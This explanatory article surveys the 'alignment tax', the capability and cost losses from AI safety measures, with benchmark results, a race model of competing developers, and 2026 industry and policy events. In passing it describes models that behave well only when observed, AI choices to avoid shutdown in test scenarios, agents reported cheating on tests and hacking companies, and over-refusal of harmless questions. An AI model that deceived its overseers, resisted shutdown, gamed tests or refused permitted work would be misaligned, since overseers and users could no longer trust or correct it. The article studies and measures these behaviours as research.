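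The estimate must not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC illustrates this with the problem of estimating an average score over the whole numbers below 2^30 (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1. Ordinary sampling estimates the average at 0.2. ARC's kind of estimator starts from an argument that the scores should balance out and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 100 results then affect the estimate only through their own share of the average, which moves it from zero to about 0.00000002. If the argument is wrong, the estimate may be badly wrong too, and ARC's remedy is to find the structure that the argument overlooked.

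This caution is appropriate for a model that might behave well only when observed, because a deceptive model's good record in testing would not be evidence about how it behaves in untested cases.

ARC has made progress on the simplest part. For one basic type of neural network, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output over random inputs more efficiently than running the network on samples. The algorithm calculates how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer. But it is guaranteed to do better only on average over networks with random weights, and training gives weights structure that makes them far from random. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs and on what the model should be aligned to. It hopes for a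 "manageable alignment tax" but has no figure for it.

### The first measurements

Researchers have mostly measured the alignment tax of existing safety training as lost ability. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study this tax, in 2021. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic compared models before and after training on human preferences. They reported that the training lowered benchmark scores for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but maintained or raised them for models with 13 and 52 billion.

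Later work did not generally support that result's suggestion that the tax would vanish as models grew. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The most effective remedy they tested was model merging, which averages a model's weights from before and after training. It reduced the decline but did not quite eliminate it.

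### Reasoning models after safety training

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have shown some of the largest losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason, and fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. In one version of the data, DirectRefusal, each answer had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the answers in the other, drawn from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning.

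They measured ability as average accuracy on three math and science tests, and harm as the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
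| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 7 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 31. The reasoning model before safety training is the right baseline for an alignment tax because it is the model a careless developer would release. DirectRefusal also left the model 8 points less accurate than the ordinary model, which had neither reasoning nor safety training, but reduced harmful answers from the ordinary model's 16.7% to 0.8%. Unless that reduction was worth 8 points of accuracy, the developer would have done better to skip both kinds of training.

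Training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors, and training with SafeChain took about fifteen. In Leike's terms, the development tax was negligible but the performance tax was severe.

Results varied between models. After SafeChain training, another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only 1 point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. SafeChain's answers came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training on familiar-looking text does less damage. The safety gain was also smaller for this model, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer.

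These experiments used a deliberately simple recipe, and the worst results may reflect that recipe more than safety training in general. With DirectRefusal, the model was trained on a thousand examples of thinking briefly and then refusing, and none of solving a problem. One of the three tests, AIME24, also has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss on it is a difference of three problems.

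Other researchers have tried to keep the safety and avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists methods that use better safety examples or freeze the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that a program can verify.

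### Protecting general ability

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the loss to interference. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples. A step that makes the model safer may also make it worse at something else.

Their method removes that part of the step. It works as follows:

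1. The developer collects small sets of examples of abilities worth keeping, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. One or two hundred examples per ability were enough.
2. Every few steps, the method calculates the directions in which changing the parameters would most affect performance on those examples.
3. For each safety step, it subtracts whatever lies along the protected directions and applies the rest.

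In a model with only two parameters, if the safety step was (3, 4) and the protected direction was (1, 0), the method would apply (0, 4). In general, the method replaces the safety step g with g − U(Uᵀg), where the columns of the matrix U are the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. For a very small step, the error on the protected examples doesn't change. Real steps are larger, so the protection is only approximate.

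The researchers trained two models on 10,000 safety examples in two stages, with and without the protection. The baseline was the instruction-following model that each developer had released, which had already had some safety training. Averaging the researchers' four safety tests and six general tests separately gives these results:

| | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before | 55.8 | 56.9 |
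| Ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| With protection | 87.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B before | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With protection | 80.0 | 47.9 |

The protection reduced the loss of general ability from about 5 points to 2 for Qwen and from about 6 points to 1 for Llama, with almost no change in average safety. However, the protected Llama model did worse on one of the safety tests, WildChat, scoring 46 compared with 59 after ordinary training.

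The paper's headline figure is less informative. The "average performance gain" for Qwen rose from 34% to 43%, but this is an average of ten percentage changes, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. Most of the nine-point rise comes from SimpleQA, a factual test on which the model answered 0.5% of questions correctly after ordinary safety training and 3% with the protection. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests.

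The new method's protection made the first stage of training take about 60% longer. The traditional remedy, mixing general examples into the training data, took more than twice as long as plain safety training and lost much of the safety. The new method protects only what the developer thinks to include. When the researchers protected helpfulness alone, factual accuracy stayed low. They tested the method on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether it works on much larger ones.

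### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also try to make a model better behaved before anyone judges its outputs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one version, they added artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

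The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two actions to choose from, one of them misaligned but tempting, for example because it would help the AI avoid a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the researchers had not used for the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Both models then went through the same training in instruction-following and safety. After that, with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%.

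The researchers measured the tax by comparing the models after this later training, so the baseline differed only in its pretraining text. Average accuracy on seven ability tests was 49% for the baseline and 45% for the fully treated model. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining, accuracy was 47% and most of the benefit remained. Losses varied across tests, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the fully treated model scored 55%, compared with 66% for the baseline.

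Tice and colleagues consider this a minimal tax. They trained each model only once because a run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The benefit is also uncertain, because choosing the good option in a two-choice question is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and these models were too weak for the researchers to test them on long tasks.

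### Who bears the cost

A single average can hide differences between users. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) removed the tendency to refuse from four large open models and compared the modified models with the originals. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. They measured the alignment tax by how often the judge preferred the modified version.

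For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the alignment tax was higher in the other languages than in English, and protection against harmful requests was often weaker too. The differences were smaller for Llama 3.3. Outright refusals explained only part of the tax. When both versions answered, the judge often found the safety-trained version's answer less detailed or less practical.

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. The judge preferred the version without the safety mechanism 57% of the time in English but only 48% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers explain that Qwen3's safety training largely fails to take effect outside English, so speakers of those languages lose less helpfulness because they get less protection. They found the same pattern when they trained two smaller Qwen3 models that differed only in whether they had seen 20,000 English safety examples. A low tax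 can therefore mean that the safety measure isn't working, so a measured tax is hard to interpret without also measuring the safety gained.

These percentages are not comparable with lost benchmark points. A model would score 50% against an exact copy of itself if the judge never declared a tie, and a preference for one answer doesn't measure how much better that answer was.

### Can the tax be negative?

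Some alignment researchers argue that the best safety techniques will make systems more capable, so developers will adopt them out of self-interest. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It made models less toxic and much more useful, and every leading developer adopted it for commercial reasons. GPT-4, for instance, was better behaved and more useful than the pretrained model OpenAI made it from.

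The alignment tax should be measured against a model trained only for helpfulness, not against the pretrained model. A developer who cared only about sales would still train the model to follow instructions and would leave out only the training to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a pretrained model completes 40 of 100 tasks, training for helpfulness raises this to 70, and training for both helpfulness and harmlessness raises it to 67. The fully trained model completes 27 more tasks than the pretrained model, but the alignment tax is the three tasks it loses relative to the model trained only for helpfulness.

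Small gains on single tests are weak evidence too. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised Llama's GPQA score from 23% to 27% but lowered its instruction-following score from 67% to 43%. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so some reported gains may be noise.

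Supporters of the idea can reply that a technique invented for safety might turn out to be the most efficient way to gain some ability. They point to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was better than its predecessors at solving problems and at resisting attempts to make it misbehave. If a technique raised ability so much that no competitor could do without it, even a careless developer would use it and get its safety benefits with no alignment tax. But any remaining danger would need further measures, and those could still have a positive tax.

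A deeper objection is that training on human approval teaches a model to avoid only those harmful actions that people can recognise as bad. It does nothing about the ones people fail to recognise, and may make them harder to notice. The training still makes the product worth more to its owner, and customers may trust it more. If the product's success also leads companies to build more powerful systems sooner, the total risk could rise even though each model behaves better. A safety technique that pays for itself will spread quickly. Its spread is evidence that it improves the product, but developers still have to find out separately whether it makes the product safe.

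## How the size of the tax trades off against coordination

When a safety technique's benefits don't offset its alignment tax, someone has to be willing to accept the tax. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described two ways to deal with this. Developers could agree to build AI that does what people want, even though each would gain an advantage from AI built only to be effective. Or researchers could make enough technical progress that nobody has to choose between the two. In a summary of these ideas, markovial and Dakara call the willingness to accept the tax "the will to pay the tax".

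The two approaches can substitute for each other, because developers use the aligned system when

tax < largest tax they will bear.

Technical research lowers the alignment tax, and coordination raises the tax developers will accept. Suppose an overseer adds 40% to the cost of an answer and developers will accept only 15%. They would adopt it if researchers cut the tax to 10%, or if a new law made them willing to accept 45%. A filter that adds 1%, like Anthropic's weapons filter, needs very little coordination.

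Christiano thought that doing 10% more technical research in advance would take very few resources, while a comparable change in how people behave would be an "epic project". But he also thought that people's behaviour accounted for more of the uncertainty about the outcome. So it may be easier to make progress on research, even if people's willingness to accept the tax matters more. Progress on either also helps the other, because a smaller tax makes an agreement easier to reach, and an agreement to slow down gives researchers more time to reduce the tax.

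### Pressure and inconvenience

Redwood Research gave a similar model in 2021, in which AI companies will align their systems if the pressure to use reliable techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. The pressure can come from a company's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers.

A technique can be inconvenient in ways that a measured tax leaves out. Redwood gave the example of a technique that required developers to write their training code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than the usual Python. The finished model might be just as good and cheap to run, but the existing machine-learning tools are in Python, and a company would be very reluctant to rebuild them. A technique might also require skills that the company lacks. Redwood had the impression that machine-learning researchers dislike working with human labellers and therefore underuse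 methods that need them. This dislike could slow the adoption of a human overseer even where a company can afford one.

Redwood guessed that about 30% of the risk of an AI accident came from cases where researchers had more or less solved the alignment problem in time but companies didn't use the solution. It would have been surprised if companies refused an easy-to-use technique. It worried more that they would refuse somewhat inconvenient ones, and it saw much of its own work as making those easier to adopt. It thought that enough pressure could make the whole world use a technique that was only somewhat uncompetitive, but that even a lot of pressure might not be enough for a less competitive one.

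### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to take precautions. Suppose a careful developer needs 12 months to finish a project, and its closest rival will finish four months later, in month 16. The table shows what happens if precautions lengthen the careful developer's project.

| Tax in time | Careful developer finishes | If the rival takes no precautions | If the rival pays the same tax |
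|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Month 14.4 | Ahead by 1.6 months | Ahead by 4.8 months |
| 33% | Month 16 | Level | Ahead by 5.3 months |
| 50% | Month 18 | Behind by 2 months | Ahead by 6 months |

The careful developer stays ahead with any tax smaller than its lead divided by the length of its project, here 4 months out of 12, or 33%. A 20% tax adds 2.4 months, which leaves it in front. A 50% tax adds six months, and it falls behind unless the rival also slows down. The rival could slow down by less and still tie, since a 12.5% tax would add two months to its 16-month project.

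Christiano expected real leads to be small, because he thought that by the time anyone developed very capable AI, the world would probably already be full of AI that was almost as good. With a lead of two weeks on a 12-month project, a developer could accept a tax of at most about 4% without falling behind.

Rejection sampling mainly adds to the cost of running an AI, which need not delay development. It does cause delay if a developer is using the AI to build its next system and has no spare computing power. If the AI does half the work on a 12-month project, an overseer that doubles the computation per accepted output adds six months. One that increases the computation by 1% adds less than two days.

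### A model of the race

The table takes the rival's behaviour as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let every team choose its precautions in response to the others. Their model has five assumptions:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ with equal probability.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
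3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI and wins the race.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

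They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

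s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If a team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-strongest. It uses its lead for safety, much like the careful developer in the earlier example.

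Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, and halving the enmity lowers it. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing, because a team that doesn't know how strong it is can't tell whether it needs to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues found this result surprising.

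Whether learning about rivals raises or lowers the risk depends on the other parameters. With less enmity, the table shows a lower risk when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. But with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 42% when teams know everyone's capability and 33% when they know only their own. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes a large risk only if it is weak, which requires all the others to be weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong winner takes a large risk if the runner-up is close behind.

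Adding teams can also lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, if each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be capable enough not to gamble.

### Adding the tax to the model

In the model, complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. One can add an alignment tax by letting complete safety lower the score by τ points instead, so that the score is c − τs. Dividing every score by τ doesn't change who wins, so this is the original race with μ/τ in place of μ. Halving the tax therefore has the same effect as doubling the range of capabilities.

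When teams know no capabilities, they choose complete safety if

τ ≤ μ/(en).

With μ = 1, five teams and e = 1, they will bear a tax of up to 0.2 points. If they trust one another enough to halve e, they will bear 0.4. If they also merge into two teams, they will bear 1. Researchers could achieve complete safety in the original five-team race by cutting the tax from 1 to 0.2, and diplomats could achieve it by building trust and arranging mergers. (These are points of the model's score, so a τ of 0.2 doesn't mean 20% extra cost.)

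Armstrong and colleagues suggest ways to reduce enmity, such as sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They also suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

The model's probabilities depend on strong simplifications, so they are not forecasts. The model assumes that one winner takes everything, that all teams dislike one another equally, and that they choose their precautions only once. If many companies share the market and release new systems every few months, a team that comes second this time can still do well, so it has less reason to take risks. The model also assumes that precautions only hurt a team's chances of winning. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, a reader suggested that some kinds of safety may be necessary for a system to work in the real world, which would give teams an incentive to provide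 them. The same reader proposed adding a government regulator, which the original model lacks.

The finding that information increases risk concerns what teams know about one another's capability. It does not count against inspecting companies, because an inspector would report whether they were keeping their safety promises, and the model does not include such promises. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements. But their result suggests that an inspector should be careful about revealing how close each company is to the next breakthrough.

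### Can competing developers bear more than a small tax?

Some people think competition leaves room for only a very small tax. Leike, for example, thought even 10% might be prohibitive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. If this is right, researchers have to make the tax tiny, because there is little hope of persuading anyone to accept a large one.

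However, companies in competitive markets do pay for things that their rivals could skip. Redwood pointed out that pressure from employees, customers and others leads companies to spend money on animal welfare and reducing environmental damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar case for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

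His evidence comes from his own company's recruiting, and he doesn't quantify the alignment tax that other companies accepted as a result. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how important the practice is. He also objects that a company that leads to set an example encourages others to race on capabilities too. Recruits can also only reward practices they know about. Their influence could plausibly get companies to adopt a filter with a 1% alignment tax, but is much less likely to make them accept a six-month delay.

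Liability can support a larger tax by making a company pay for harm to others, but only up to what it can afford. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he and thezvi think liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety.

Law can support the largest tax because it can impose the tax on every competitor it covers. Even a perfect law would not remove all the pressure to deploy AI early. Christiano thought that without any competition, people would still want to deploy early to become richer, but that the problem might be about a third as large.

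### When everyone pays

A tax is much easier to bear when rivals pay it too. Suppose several companies sell answers for $1 each, and each answer costs 80 cents to produce. An overseer adds 10% to this cost, or eight cents. If only one company uses the overseer and keeps its price at $1, its profit per answer falls from 20 cents to 12, a loss of 40%. If it charges $1.08, many customers will switch to its rivals.

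If all the companies use the overseer, each can charge $1.08 and still earn 20 cents an answer. They lose only the customers who won't pay $1.08 to anyone. If that is 5% of sales, each company's profit falls by 5%. The careful company loses eight times as much profit if it is the only one using the overseer.

A company outside the agreement can still charge $1, so an agreement that leaves out serious competitors can fail even if everyone in it cooperates. One response is to keep outsiders from catching up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei calls for a slowdown and also supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A longer lead over outsiders gives the agreement's members more time for precautions. But the restrictions may also make outsiders less willing to join an agreement later.

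Companies inside an agreement also have a reason to cheat. Suppose everyone has agreed to precautions that make work take 50% longer. In 12 months, an honest company does work that would otherwise take eight, while a company that secretly skips the precautions does 12 months' work. The cheater gains four months, which is the whole lead in the earlier example. If inspectors catch it after one month, it gains only about ten days.

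As with penalties for an AI agent, a smaller fine can deter cheating when detection is more likely. If a company saves $100 million by skipping an overseer but forfeits that saving when caught, the fine has to exceed $400 million when the chance of getting caught is 20%, but only $25 million when it is 80%. Without inspection, an honest company can't be sure that its competitors are paying for an overseer too.

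### What developers paid in 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described growing agreement among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but also that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each does better individually by not cooperating. The year's main measures differed in how much of a burden they placed on a developer and in whether rivals had to bear it too.

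| Measure | Cost | Who bears it | Do rivals have to match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Safeguards and risk reports, with delays only in some situations | Anthropic | No |
| Government restrictions on new models | Weeks of suspension, or a delayed and restricted release | Anthropic and OpenAI | Officials restricted a rival with similar capabilities |
| The letter "Pacing the Frontier" | None directly | Nobody | No |
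| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and a risk to trade secrets | Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Companies that signed | No, it is voluntary |
| State safety laws | Compliance with safety requirements | Developers that the laws cover | Yes, if the laws cover them |

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Other leading developers had made related promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier review of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development.

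Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended Anthropic's unconditional commitment. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what all developers do. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It still promises to keep certain protections, such as its filters meant to block help with weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

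An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own systems, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

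Under the policy, Anthropic makes no such promise when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. In the race model, a small lead makes the strongest team cut its precautions. Anthropic also gives no figure for a "significant" lead, so outsiders can't tell whether it would use all four months in the earlier example or only one. The promise to delay also requires clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic can go ahead when it is unsure.

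Under the appendix, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. So even without an agreement, researchers can influence the company by making safeguards inexpensive enough to copy.

The value of the old pledge is disputed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* presented the change as the loss of the company's core commitment. The personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause alone. It may therefore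 have sacrificed little to keep the pledge up to then, and it withdrew the pledge before keeping it could require a large sacrifice.

### Restrictions from outside

The government made Anthropic and OpenAI give up sales later in the year. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide it into restricted tiers.

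This is close to a tax on everyone. OpenAI could not win Anthropic's customers for long by offering a comparable model without restrictions, because comparable models came under restrictions too. The episode shows that developers can survive losing weeks of revenue when the government imposes the loss, but not that they would accept a similar loss voluntarily. Limiting who can use a model also doesn't make the model better aligned.

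### A letter that asked for tools

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also said that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

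The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown at the time, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, so the companies could endorse the letter without giving up revenue or time. The letter is valuable as preparation, because if developers later want to slow down, they will need a way to check that the others are slowing down too, and building one may take years.

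### Letting evaluators in

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve AI capabilities more slowly, though not stop training models. In his view, slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous systems behave. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

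He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

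Anthropic committed itself only to step 1, inspection, and had not yet accepted the much larger burden of a slowdown. Amodei compared inspection to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and considered it the key to verifying any agreement about pace. Some of the coordination in step 2 would be legally difficult without help from governments.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. No rule required OpenAI to match Anthropic, but it did, as expected in a race to the top. Elon Musk also supported Amodei's call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce their sales without stopping the race to develop those capabilities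 or preventing accidents during training or internal use.

Amodei's position as a market leader made some people suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

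The earlier arithmetic supports part of this worry. When the same 50% tax applied to both developers, the leader's advantage grew from four months to six. If both had instead stopped for six months, it would have stayed at four. So the leader has a reason to favour a proportional slowdown over a pause of fixed length, even if either policy would give safety researchers the time they need. A slowdown may still be a good idea, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leader to design it.

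Governments were less receptive than rival companies. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. In the race model's terms, both reactions are signs of high enmity, which reduces the tax either side will accept.

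### From promises to law

By November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps across the industry. Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in late September, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that spends money on better controls cannot be sure that the other signatories will do the same. It may still help, because employees and investors can hold a company to its public promise.

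Voluntary policies can also become a basis for binding ones. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. When a legislature makes a careful company's practice a legal duty, that company's costs may hardly change, but competitors that had avoided those costs must then pay them too.

State legislators wanted to keep strengthening such rules. The lead sponsors of three state laws said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies should serve as a warning. But a state law can't bind a developer with no business in the state. Different rules in different states can also add costs that do little for safety, and companies sometimes ask for federal law to override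 state law for this reason. Amodei opposed a broad override and wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

Amodei proposed that federal law require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide a way to control the overall pace of development. Assessments and audits mostly take staff time and money. Speed limits could delay a company by months, which few companies will accept unless their rivals face the same limits. Amodei said that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards following these principles. He also claimed, as an interested party, that it had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

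The real cost of such a law depends on what it makes companies do. In his December response, thezvi doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily manipulate. He noted that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own policy alongside it. A company can produce a document at little expense without changing how it trains or checks its models, so two companies that file equally good reports may have very different alignment taxes.

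Embedded evaluators could reveal the difference, but according to thezvi, the companies were letting them in without full employee access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can read a company's safety reports but not its training records might miss a training run that skipped the agreed precautions. To rule that out, companies would have to trust evaluators with the secrets that keep the companies ahead of their rivals.
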